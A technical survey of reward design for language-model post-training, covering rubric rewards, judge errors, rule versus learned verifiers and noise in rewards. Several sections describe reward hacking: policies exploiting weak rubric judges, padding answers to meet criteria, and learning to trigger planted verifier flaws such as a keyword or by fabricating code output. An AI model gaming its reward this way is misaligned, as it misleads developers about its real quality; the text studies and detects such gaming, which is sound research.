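Preference data can replace reference answers as the source of criteria. In *AutoRule*, Wang and Xiong (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 a set of 256 response pairs, asked it to justify the preferred response in each, and had it extract general rules from its reasoning. It then merged duplicates, which typically cut the list to 1 or 2 percent of its original length. One resulting rule is that the response should seek clarification when a request is ambiguous. During training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct judged whether a response followed each rule. Wang and Xiong rescaled the share of rules followed and added it to the score of a learned reward model. *AutoRule* also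 calls this a rule-based reward, although a language model does the checking.

On the AlpacaEval 2.0 helpfulness test, the trained model beat GPT-4 Turbo 21.6 percent of the time after a correction for length. The best baseline, which used only the learned reward model, won 16.8 percent of the time, so the relative gain was 28.6 percent. But the judge had to reject any response that was not concise, whatever the rule. When Wang and Xiong removed either the rescaling or the demand for brevity, the win rate fell to between 14.5 and 16.5 percent, so the extracted rules alone don't explain the improvement.

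Wang and Xiong also trained for two passes over the data to look for reward hacking. After step 52, win rates fell for two of the three baselines but stayed high with AutoRule. The third baseline, whose training settings were tuned to control length, also held up on prompts like those in training, but did about 5 points worse on AlpacaEval.

A model can also learn to write rubrics. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Rubric-ARM, which trains a rubric generator and a judge together. The generator reads a prompt and writes criteria, and the judge uses them to choose between two responses. If the choice matches the preference label, the model being trained gets a reward of 1. The researchers first trained the judge with the generator fixed, then the generator with the judge fixed, and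 repeated the cycle.

Rubric-ARM was tested on a prompt about whether a thumb war is violent. Two other judge models focused on war in general instead, and one of them chose a response about armed conflict. Rubric-ARM generated a criterion requiring the response to say whether a thumb war is violent, and chose the correct response.

Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8 on a set of reward-model benchmarks, compared with 70.1 for an earlier system whose generator and judge were trained separately. But the earlier system used only supervised fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning may account for some of the gain. Starting each cycle with the generator instead of the judge lowered the average to 72.4, probably because an untrained judge gives the generator a noisy signal.

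To use these comparisons as a reward, the team had the judge compare each rollout with the response the policy gives when it always picks the most probable next token. The judge compared each pair in both orders, and the reward was half a point for each win by the rollout. Training with this reward raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score on tests of instruction following and helpfulness from 46.8 to 55.4. Training with RM-R1, a judge that also reasons before choosing, raised the same model's average to 52.3.

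### When the judge wrongly credits a criterion

Training against a rubric can go wrong in two ways, whoever writes it. The judge may credit a criterion that the response does not meet, or the rubric may leave out something that matters. Mahmoud and colleagues separated these failures in May 2026.

To study judge error, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with rubrics, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). At each checkpoint, a panel of three newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses against the same criteria. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92 percent of both.

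The team then measured what share of the criteria newly credited by the training judge since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier, were rejected by all three panel models, weighting the criteria by points. With the weak judge, this exploitation rate rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. The reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science.

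HealthBench scores followed the same pattern. The score of the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. The other policy reached 0.316 by the end. The exploitation rate also climbed by about 25 points when the team trained larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, against the weak judge.

Judges wrongly credited criteria mostly in three ways, each about equally common. If a criterion requires the response to recommend an ambulance and explain why, a judge might credit a response that recommends one without explaining why, infer the recommendation from a remark that the symptoms are serious, or accept advice to see a doctor instead. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same.

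Some of the strong judge's apparent errors may be mistakes by the panel. On responses graded by medical and science experts, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel models did. The steep rise with the weak judge is more convincing, because the HealthBench scores also fell.

A developer who cannot afford such a panel can look for a warning of reward hacking in the policy itself. Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled responses, and measured how much less probable those responses were without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, whereas the training reward peaked at or near the end. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead studies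 detection by adding known biases to a judge and examining how they trigger hacking.

### When the rubric leaves something out

A perfect judge would not fix an incomplete rubric. Suppose a rubric has only the two positive criteria from the chest pain example, worth 5 and 3 points. A short, accurate response that recommends an ambulance but doesn't mention a heart attack scores 5/8. A long response that includes both but invents three drug interactions scores 8/8. The judge has graded every criterion correctly, but training favours the worse response because no criterion penalises false claims.

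Mahmoud and colleagues found this pattern in the medical policy trained with the strong judge. When the three panel models judged with the rubric, they preferred the trained policy's response to the original model's on 85.8 percent of prompts. Without the rubric, the same models preferred the original on 78.4 percent. They also rated the responses from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric:

| Quality | Original model | After training |
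|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The policy's responses had grown from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The rubrics encouraged this, since 90.2 percent of their weight went to things a response should contain and only 8.6 percent to avoiding errors or unwanted content. It is much easier to list the facts that belong in an answer than to anticipate all the ways it could be misleading. During training, the share of content criteria that responses satisfied rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of avoidance criteria they satisfied fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 percent.

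A stronger judge reduced the damage. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 with the weak judge and by 0.31 with the strong one. Judge error had evidently caused some of the decline. An even better judge could reduce that part further, but it could not penalise a fault that no criterion mentions.

The judges' instructions in the comparison without rubrics may exaggerate the problem, because they emphasized false claims and required a long list with several mistakes to score below a shorter accurate answer. The rubrics underweighted these faults, though many users would want judges to look for them. The link between the decline in ratings and the rubrics' weights is also only a correlation, because the team did not train a policy on more balanced rubrics. They report a smaller decline on HealthBench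 prompts and note that HealthBench's own rubrics are more balanced, with 22.5 percent of their weight on avoiding faults. That balance cannot explain the smaller decline in ratings, because neither the training nor these ratings used the HealthBench rubrics.

### Rubrics that distinguish excellent answers

One reply is to look for missing criteria among the best answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that scoring mistakes among these answers do the most harm. When the training objective includes a KL penalty, the ideal policy multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty, and then normalizes the results. If β is 0.2, a reward of 1.0 multiplies the probability by 148 before normalization, while a reward of 0.5 multiplies it by only 12. Wrongly giving a response the top score therefore distorts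 the policy far more than confusing two poor responses.

One method for refining rubrics starts with a rubric and several answers from strong models. It scores the answers, then asks GPT-4.1 to identify what distinguishes the top two and revise the rubric. The process then repeats. For one medical prompt, two answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one answer mentioned.

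Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on medical prompts and compared it with Qwen3-8B, a finished model of the same size. The trained model won 21.7 percent of comparisons with the initial rubrics and 34.4 percent with the refined ones. In longer runs, its win rate began to collapse after about 160 steps with the refined rubrics, compared with 60 with the initial ones. The refined rubrics still often failed to tell good answers apart. They picked the better of two strong answers 47.9 percent of the time, up from 40.3 percent. Ties counted as mistakes, so a score below 50 percent doesn't mean the rubrics did worse than guessing.

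This approach can fill gaps in a rubric, but it may also worsen the imbalance found by Mahmoud and colleagues. The most common type of revision, at 16.7 percent, required responses to state something explicitly. Only 6.6 percent of revisions introduced penalties or prohibitions, and comparing stronger answers produced fewer such revisions than comparing weaker ones.

### More robust ways to score a rubric

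Other designs change how the score is computed. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a program for every criterion that a program can check. If the policy must read the time from a picture of a clock, a language model that hasn't seen the correct time extracts the time stated in the response, and a program compares it with the correct one. A judge scores the remaining criteria without seeing the picture. Otherwise it might work out the answer itself and credit a response that never stated it, much like the judge that inferred the advice to call an ambulance.

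Their reward also prevents minor successes from making up for a major failure. With an ordinary weighted sum, a response that misses an essential 5-point criterion can still earn 3/8 by meeting a minor 3-point one. Their reward gives a response 0 if it fails any essential criterion or only partly satisfies two of them.

On three training datasets, the method raised the average score across 15 benchmarks of questions about images by 0.8 to 1.7 points over ordinary RLVR. Most of these questions have definite answers, so the results are little evidence of how well the method works for long medical advice. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites similar evidence that the two kinds of reward work well together. One study it covers used automatic checks for closed questions and rubrics for open ones, and the combination did better than either alone.

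*Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly removes some criteria at each training step and scores all rollouts for a prompt on the rest. This makes it harder for the policy to exploit the reward with a fixed template, but it cannot add criteria missing from the original rubric.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose adding more criteria that penalise specific faults but did not test this. Gunjal and colleagues' results suggest this may be difficult. Removing the pitfall criteria from their rubrics left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2 percent, perhaps because it is hard for a model to predict which mistakes a policy will make.

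Careless wording could be another reason. The pitfall in their bicarbonate rubric describes a mistake, failing to mention the risks of overcorrection, while the pitfall in a chemistry rubric is a requirement not to make a certain false assumption. Both carry −1 point, so a program that adds up the points for the criteria a response meets would penalise the chemistry response for avoiding the mistake.

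## Coverage: which tasks each kind of reward can score

Rubrics let developers train on questions like the one about chest pain, where no program could score the whole answer. The main argument for learned evaluators in general is that they cover more than rules do. But coverage can mean three different things, and a reward can have a lot of one kind and little of another.

*Prompt coverage* is the share of prompts that a reward can score. An answer match can score "How many minutes are in half a day?", which has a stored answer, but not a request to recommend a cheap hotel in Hong Kong. *Answer coverage*, or recall, is the share of correct answers that the reward marks as correct. *Quality coverage* is the share of a good response's qualities that the reward measures; an answer match, for example, measures only the final answer. Nobody can measure quality coverage exactly, because there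 is no agreed list of these qualities.

| Reward | Prompts it can score | Correct answers it recognises | Qualities it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer match | Those with a short stored answer | Most in maths, far fewer in general science | Final answer |
| Code tests | Programming tasks with tests | Nearly all, if the tests are right | Behaviour on the tested inputs |
| Model verifier | Those with a stored answer, including one in words | Usually more than an answer match | Final answer |
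| Fact checker | Those whose answers make claims that documents can settle | True claims for which it finds evidence | Factual accuracy |
| Rubric | Those with written criteria | Depends on the judge and the criteria | Whatever the criteria name |
| Preference reward model | Any, but not equally well | Ranks responses without accepting or rejecting them | Whatever influenced the labellers |

Replacing an answer match with a model verifier can therefore improve prompt and answer coverage, but not quality coverage.

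### How many prompts a rule can check

One argument against relying on rules alone is that they cover too few tasks. On this view, much of what people want from a model has no checkable answer, so a rule gives no useful signal for it, and training on checkable tasks does not improve performance on other tasks. Developers would therefore need another kind of reward for everything outside maths and code.

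Many tasks have no checkable answer, but the number depends heavily on who chooses the prompts. In a 2025 preprint on verifiers for many subjects, Su and colleagues reported that 60.3 percent of mathematics exam questions and 45.4 percent of exam questions from many domains had a single-term numerical answer, which a rule can check. The preprint doesn't explain the counting method, and the version published in 2026 omits both figures. The second figure may include one-term answers that aren't numbers, because it is surprisingly high given that medicine and law were the most common subjects in the team's exam data.

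Popular benchmarks make rules look more widely usable than this. The reference answers in the MATH test set average 1.3 words. Those in Su and colleagues' school mathematics data, from Chinese educational websites, average 34 to 54 words because many include an explanation or answer several sub-questions.

Developers can also select prompts to suit the rule. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an open post-training recipe from Amazon. In its first reinforcement learning stage, 83.5 percent of the 121,161 prompts ask for a boxed answer, which a program compares with a short stored answer. The team discarded any problem on which a strong model, GPT-OSS-120B, never earned the reward. This removes broken problems, but it probably also removes sound ones whose correct answers the checker doesn't recognise. High coverage of such a training set therefore shows little about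 the tasks left out.

Rules can also score some tasks that look open-ended. One instruction in Rufus-Air asks for exactly three paragraphs, each under 40 words, with the word "therefore" used once. A program can check these requirements on any topic, but not whether the paragraphs are good. In another task, the policy must use a simulated music service's tools to create a playlist of an artist's most popular tracks. A program then inspects the service's database, so the wording of the reply doesn't affect the score.

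Everyday requests are harder to score against stored answers. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 5,000 chat prompts by subject. Only 4.4 percent concerned mathematics or statistics, while 24.0 percent concerned technology and computing and 13.3 percent arts, literature and entertainment. Some prompts outside mathematics and statistics could have had stored answers, because about a third of the 5,000 came from FLAN, a collection of older language-processing tasks. But a teacher's request for help designing a science project has no single correct answer to store.

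### When a rule scores free-form answers

A rule can still score answers to a question whose reference answer is in words, but the score may be misleading. One psychology question in Su and colleagues' data is about how to classify an activity in which students "bomb" each other with compliments, and the reference answer is "Self-awareness guidance". A string match would reject the paraphrase "guidance on self-awareness".

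Such errors can do more damage as training continues. Su and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on growing numbers of exam questions from many subjects, using either a rule or their 7-billion-parameter verifier to assign rewards. Before this training, the model answered 15.0 percent of the test questions correctly.

| Training questions | Accuracy with the rule (%) | Accuracy with the verifier (%) |
|---|---|---|
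| 20,000 | 26.2 | 30.8 |
| 60,000 | 20.1 | 33.3 |
| 100,000 | 16.9 | 35.0 |

By 100,000 questions, training with the rule had lost nearly all its early gain. The preprint reports that accuracy on school mathematics rose from 58.2 to 63.1 percent with the rule and then fell to 51.7, while accuracy with the verifier ended at 65.0.

The cause is unclear, partly because the two versions of the paper describe the rule differently but report the same results. In the preprint, the rule checked whether the reference appeared in the answer, which a policy could exploit by listing many possibilities. The published version describes an exact match on the final answer, which would mostly reject correct answers that were worded differently. Either way, the policy would have performed better with less training, so a rule can be worse than no signal.

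A learned verifier doesn't cover all subjects equally well either. Su and colleagues had people judge 500 test responses and compared their verdicts with those of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The model's verdicts matched the human ones on 94 percent of responses in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, but on 89 percent in the applied sciences, which include medicine. The reference answers in this test averaged only about four words, so the agreement may not hold for longer ones.

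Results also depend on whether the verifier gives a yes-or-no verdict or a soft score. When the small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct supplied soft scores without any training as a verifier, REINFORCE lowered the policy's accuracy to 10.9 percent. Su and colleagues explain that small models often give correct answers too low a probability, even when their yes-or-no verdict would be right. With the same verifier, GRPO brought the policy to 27.1 percent, perhaps because it divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges small differences between scores.

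### Changing the prompts and the reward separately

It is harder to test whether training on checkable tasks improves performance on other tasks, because RLVR and RLHF usually differ in both their prompts and their rewards. If a model trained by RLHF writes better letters than one trained by RLVR, either difference could be the reason.

Yin and colleagues separated the two. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base repeatedly with the same algorithm, PPO, and 5,000 prompts each time, changing only the source of the prompts and the reward. The prompts came from three collections:

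- competition problems from MATH
- questions from WebInstruct, mostly on science and engineering, with some on business, economics and history
- open-ended chat prompts from a collection called UltraFeedback

Some runs used a rule to score the maths answers, and others used general-verifier, a small model, to score the WebInstruct answers. The remaining runs used an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family.

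The WebInstruct questions and general-verifier come from General-Reasoner, a 2025 project that extended RLVR beyond mathematics by turning knowledge from many fields into questions with checkable answers. The project trained its 4-billion-parameter model on 230,000 such questions, 46 times as many as Yin and colleagues used in any single-stage run.

In the table, AIME is the average score over the 2024, 2025 and 2026 competitions, and HumanEval tests programming. The last two columns show how often Qwen2-72B-Instruct rated the model's chat responses above those of older GPT-4 models. AlpacaEval 2 corrects for response length.

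| Prompts and reward | MATH-500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths, rule | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| WebInstruct, general-verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| WebInstruct, reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
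| Half maths, half chat, reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| General-Reasoner-4B | 77.0 | 16.1 | 85.4 | 30.3 | 65.0 |

Training on chat prompts with the reward model used no reference answers and scored 79.2 on MATH-500, nearly matching the 79.8 from training on maths problems with rule-based rewards. On AlpacaEval 2, the chat run scored 61.2 and the maths run scored 29.9.

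Maths training still raised the AlpacaEval score from 4.3 to 29.9, so training on checkable tasks can improve other abilities. But part of this gain may come from learning to finish an answer. On Arena-Hard, 25.6 percent of the untrained model's responses ran into the length limit, compared with 3.2 percent after maths training. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was already an assistant, and rule-scored maths raised its AlpacaEval score only from 20.8 to 23.3, while chat prompts with the reward model raised it to 35.1.

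When the training prompts were maths problems, replacing the rule with the reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval, whereas replacing general-verifier with the reward model on WebInstruct prompts added 12.7. Yin and colleagues suggest that WebInstruct's broader questions leave more room for responses to differ in ways other than the final answer. Among the runs that used the reward model, the AlpacaEval score rose steadily as the prompts became more conversational.

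General-Reasoner was trained on far more checkable questions but scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval, so covering more prompts did not make up for a reward that measures only the final answer.

Chat prompts have no reference answers, so no run could score them with a verifier. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the 61.2 came from the prompts alone. Exposure to conversations is probably not enough, since supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 chat examples from another collection left the model at 2.6.

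### Why chat training improved mathematics

The gain on MATH-500 is surprising because so few of the chat prompts concerned mathematics. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong preference reward model may have learned something about correctness and good reasoning. This is plausible, because people comparing answers often prefer the correct one.

Alternatively, the base model may already have been able to solve many of these problems and needed only a little training to do so more consistently. This would fit the experiments in which even random rewards improved some Qwen models. Most of the gain came early. After one pass through the chat prompts, the model reached 77.2 on MATH-500, and 14 more passes added only two points. A separate run with about 1,000 chat prompts reached 76.4.

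Results from repeated attempts are mixed. Across the three AIME competitions, the untrained model solved 33.3 percent of problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 38.9 percent after training on rule-scored maths and 36.7 percent after chat training. On the 2026 competition alone, the untrained model solved 36.7 percent, compared with 30.0 percent after maths training and 26.7 percent after chat training. That competition has only 30 problems, so the gaps are two and three problems.

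Yin and colleagues argue that the model learned to reason better, not just to format its answers. Only 1.8 percent of the base model's MATH-500 responses contained correct reasoning but failed on format. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6 percent to about 20 percent in the four trained models they examined. But they counted repetitive and otherwise broken output as reasoning errors, so some of the improvement may come from more coherent output. The study doesn't include a run with random rewards, which would have helped separate these explanations.

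A reward model may also improve a policy less when the policy already reasons well. In experiments by Aggarwal and colleagues, training with a Skywork reward model barely raised a policy's scores on maths competitions, even though the training prompts were maths problems.

For ordinary maths and code in small models, a reward model was enough to produce most of the gain, which weakens the view that each task needs its own kind of reward. For chat, the kind of reward still mattered a great deal.

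The study covers models with three to eight billion parameters, single exchanges, and training responses of at most 3,072 tokens, far less than reasoning models often write. Language models judged all the chat responses, and they may share some of the reward model's preferences. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, ranked the two models in the same order on AlpacaEval but scored both much lower than the first judge did, giving the chat-trained model 21.9 and the maths-trained one 8.9. The chat-trained model wrote longer answers, but it still led by 77.0 to 62.8 on Arena-Hard after a correction for length and formatting.

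Training with the rule still scored higher on the hardest mathematics, with 14.3 on AIME against 11.7 for chat training. This difference is uncertain, because two runs of the mixed maths and chat training that differed only in random seed were 1.5 points apart on AIME. With Qwen3-8B-Base, chat training scored higher on AIME, at 15.7 against 13.5, while training with the rule scored higher on OlympiadBench, another set of competition problems, at 46.5 against 43.4.

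### Using both rewards

Developers can use different rewards for different tasks. Yin and colleagues also trained on half maths and half chat prompts, scoring the maths with the rule and the chat with the reward model. Compared with using the reward model for both halves, this raised the MATH-500 score from 78.6 to 81.0 but lowered the AlpacaEval score from 54.0 to 46.5. The two rewards had different scales, so the team divided the reward model's scores by 20. A different divisor would have changed the balance between the two halves and might have changed the benchmark scores.

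They also tried one reward after the other:

| Order of training | MATH-500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths with the rule, then chat with the reward model | 83.2 | 14.7 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Chat with the reward model, then maths with the rule | 80.4 | 13.2 | 52.2 | 80.2 |

Training with the rule-based reward first led to better mathematics performance, and the later chat training did not undo this. These runs had two full stages of training, so they are not directly comparable with the single-stage runs.

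### How Rufus-Air divides the work

The Rufus-Air recipe uses the same broad order on a much larger model, GLM-4.5-Air-Base, with 106 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, it has seven stages of reinforcement learning:

| Stage | What determines the reward |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | Answer checks for maths, programs for puzzles, approximate string matching for science |
| Coding | Whether the program passes all selected tests |
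| Instruction following | Programs for mechanical requirements and a judge for the rest; the response must meet every one |
| General tool use | A program that checks the final state of a simulated service |
| Coding agent | Tests run after the policy has finished working in a sandbox |
| Web search | A judge that compares the final answer with a reference |
| RLHF | A Skywork reward model, with a penalty for length |

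Chang and colleagues ordered the stages partly by skill level, from basic to advanced, and partly by how easily a policy could exploit each stage's reward. The preference reward comes last, which limits the time spent optimizing it; DeepSeek-R1's developers similarly limited their preference rewards. The instruction-following stage comes earlier, even though it uses a judge, because the policy could already do most of what the judge checks and the team saw no serious exploitation.

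The team didn't test the whole sequence in a different order, so the results cannot show that this order is best. Finishing the rule-based stages first also doesn't protect what the model learned in them, since each later stage changes the same weights.

Using a rule-based reward can mean discarding tasks. The tool-use tasks came from a collection whose creators used a language-model judge to make up for imperfections in the simulated services. Chang and colleagues dropped the judge, which simplified the reward, and removed tasks that neither a strong model nor the starting policy ever passed. This removal and a difficulty filter reduced the set from 10,000 tasks to about 2,000.

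The final stage also shows that a reward model can score any prompt, but not always reliably. On varied and complex prompts from the HelpSteer3 dataset, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. The reward model also couldn't reliably assess instructions with many constraints or tasks that required tools. The team therefore used 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, an older collection of conversations about helpful and harmless behaviour. Like a rule-based reward, the reward model was used on a limited set of prompts, even though its architecture allows more.

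The last stage raised the win rate on difficult Arena-Hard prompts from 83.1 to 89.1 percent and on creative writing from 38.6 to 53.0. The official release of GLM-4.5-Air, trained from the same base model, scored 60.3 on creative writing. Chang and colleagues had not tried a reward model tuned for style. Accuracy on the 2025 AIME stayed at 90.0 percent during this stage, so the maths gain that Yin and colleagues found did not appear. But the run was short and used different prompts, and the policy had little room to improve.

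### Dividing the qualities of one response

A recipe can also use different rewards to score different qualities of the same response. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines three scores. One language model finds the checkable constraints in a prompt and writes programs to check them, another writes a rubric for the prompt, and a third applies the rubric and also gives the response a global score. If a prompt asks for a persuasive letter of under 200 words, a program could check the length and a language model could judge the persuasiveness.

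*RAP* (2026) trains a model to turn scientific papers into posters, using a reward with a fixed split of 40 percent rule-based score and 60 percent model-based score. Over 300 steps, the total reward rose from about 0.40 to 0.69, although this does not by itself show that the posters improved. The rule-based score rose early and then stayed high, while the model-based score increased more, as would be expected if the policy quickly learned the requirements that a program could check.

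Adding qualities to a reward can also make responses worse. In Rufus-Air's instruction-following stage, the criteria normally covered only what a response had to do. When Chang and colleagues added optional qualities, bringing the total to about ten criteria per prompt, the policy wrote long, repetitive responses aimed at meeting as many criteria as possible. With only the necessary criteria, responses became shorter during training.

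## Which reward errors a model learns to exploit

Rules score fewer tasks than learned evaluators. Developers who prefer rules usually accept the narrower coverage because a response's tone doesn't affect the score. A program that compares two numbers gives the same result however confident the response sounds, whereas a learned evaluator may accept a wrong answer because of its tone.

The argument assumes that rules rarely accept wrong answers, that learned evaluators often do, and that policies learn to produce the wrong answers an evaluator accepts. Each assumption has some support but also exceptions. The maths checkers that Huang and colleagues tested were about 99 percent precise, while policies learned to exploit the same group's fine-tuned verifier, a weak rubric judge, and a fact checker that rewarded irrelevant true claims. However, some rules also accept wrong answers, some learned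 evaluators have remained reliable during training, and many errors have no effect on what the policy learns.

### How random errors weaken the signal

Suppose a verifier makes its mistakes at random. It rewards a wrong response with a fixed probability, the false positive rate (FPR), and refuses to reward a correct one with another, the false negative rate (FNR). On average, a correct response earns 1 − FNR and a wrong one earns FPR. The difference between them is

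$$J=(1-\text{FNR})-\text{FPR}=1-\text{FPR}-\text{FNR}$$

Statisticians call J Youden's index. Training subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, which removes whatever correct and wrong responses earn in common and leaves the ordinary training signal multiplied by J. J is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for a coin flip.

Gupta and Joshi quote error rates that Cai and colleagues measured on MATH-500 for a rule and for a language model used as a verifier:

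| Verifier | FPR (%) | FNR (%) | Average reward if correct | Average reward if wrong | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0 | 10.4 | 0.896 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Language model | 33.6 | 16.2 | 0.838 | 0.336 | 0.50 |

If these errors were random, the rule would keep 90 percent of the signal and the language model 50 percent.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average advantage of correct responses then exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ. If half the rollouts are correct, this gap is 2.00 with a perfect verifier, 1.80 with the rule and 1.02 with the language model. On a harder prompt, where only one in ten is correct, the gaps are 3.33, 3.14 and 1.03. The language model's gap is then less than a third of the perfect verifier's, because most of the rewards it gives go to wrong answers.

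Rad and colleagues' analysis predicts that the policy improves if J is positive, drifts if it is zero and gets worse if it is negative. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python with rewards flipped at chosen rates, and accuracy changed direction at J = 0, as predicted. The analysis also predicts that with any positive J, the policy eventually becomes as accurate as it would with a perfect verifier, and that noise affects only how long this takes.

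Real training runs stop before then. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model in this experiment scored 20.8 without noise. With J at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. The difference may be because most of this model's programs were wrong, as in the calculation for hard prompts.

### How much random noise a policy tolerates

Some policies tolerate a lot of noise. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Lv and colleagues that flipped the rewards on 40 percent of questions, which lowers J to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 percent without noise. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 percent were flipped, even though J was higher, at 0.4. J therefore doesn't determine the outcome, even when the errors are random.

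It also matters whether errors affect a whole group of rollouts or individual responses. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models on short Python problems with three tests each and 16 rollouts per prompt. They flipped test results with 10 percent probability in four ways. The table shows the reward at the last common checkpoint, measured with the correct test results on 90 other problems.

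| Results flipped together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All tests for all 16 rollouts | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test for all 16 rollouts | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All tests for one rollout | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| One test for one rollout | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Errors shared by the whole group did less damage because the correct updates outweigh the occasional reversed one. For example, if four rollouts have correct rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, flipping the whole group gives 0, 1, 1 and 1, and every advantage changes sign. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the correct one, or 80 percent of it when p is 0.1.

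Flipping only the second reward gives 1, 1, 0 and 0. The correct response's advantage falls from +1.73 to +1, and the wrong response with the flipped reward also gets +1. Errors in individual rewards also affect more groups. At a rate of 10 percent per response, 81 percent of groups of 16 contain at least one error, compared with 10 percent when errors flip whole groups at the same rate.

With whole-group flips, Qwen3 8B's average over a few runs stayed within one point of the clean result at flip rates up to 20 percent and within about two points at 30 percent, but was much worse at 40 percent. The loss at 20 percent could be larger than one point, since the confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

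Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a prompt came up, which lets the errors average out. Errors from a wrong reference answer don't average out in this way, because the answer is wrong every time the prompt comes up. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Zhu and Kang that replaced reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10 percent of the reference answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

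### Errors that the policy can trigger

The most damaging errors are false positives that the policy can learn to trigger. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that whether the policy can find and reproduce an error matters more than how often the error occurs at first. Random errors mostly slow learning, while exploitable false positives can make accuracy level off early or collapse.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this on sums of decimal numbers, where a program can check every answer exactly. They planted one error at a time in the verifier and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B. The percentages in the table come from Gupta and Joshi. Accuracy with the correct verifier was 85.6 percent.

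| Planted error | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random flips | Slower learning, usually with a similar final result |
| Rejects correct answers in a common layout | Slower learning |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Much slower learning |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Levels off early |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Levels off at 64.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | Collapses to 0.6% |

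The two keywords had such different effects because they came with different habits. The policy rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and otherwise mostly reasoned correctly. The policy rewarded for "python" wrote code that it could not run and made up the output. (Writing code had gone along with correct answers for the Qwen maths model in *Spurious Rewards*, so the same habit can help one model and hurt another.)

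Egashira and colleagues measure this with the *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that responses containing a trigger would get from a correct verifier. Suppose two of four rollouts are correct, so the true advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. A trigger has a conditional advantage of +1 if it appears only in a correct response and −1 if it appears only in the wrong ones. They repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases as triggers. Phrases that were common at the start led to collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau if it was positive. Rare phrases with a negative value mostly disappeared, because the correct part of the reward made them less likely before the policy could exploit them.

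This is why J measured before training can be misleading. The verifier that rejected English answers began with a false negative rate near 100 percent, and so a J near zero, yet training recovered because Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and OLMo learned to add repetitive words that confused the language detector. The verifier that accepted nearby answers did more harm when it accepted them on only one side of the correct value. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted but pushed the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

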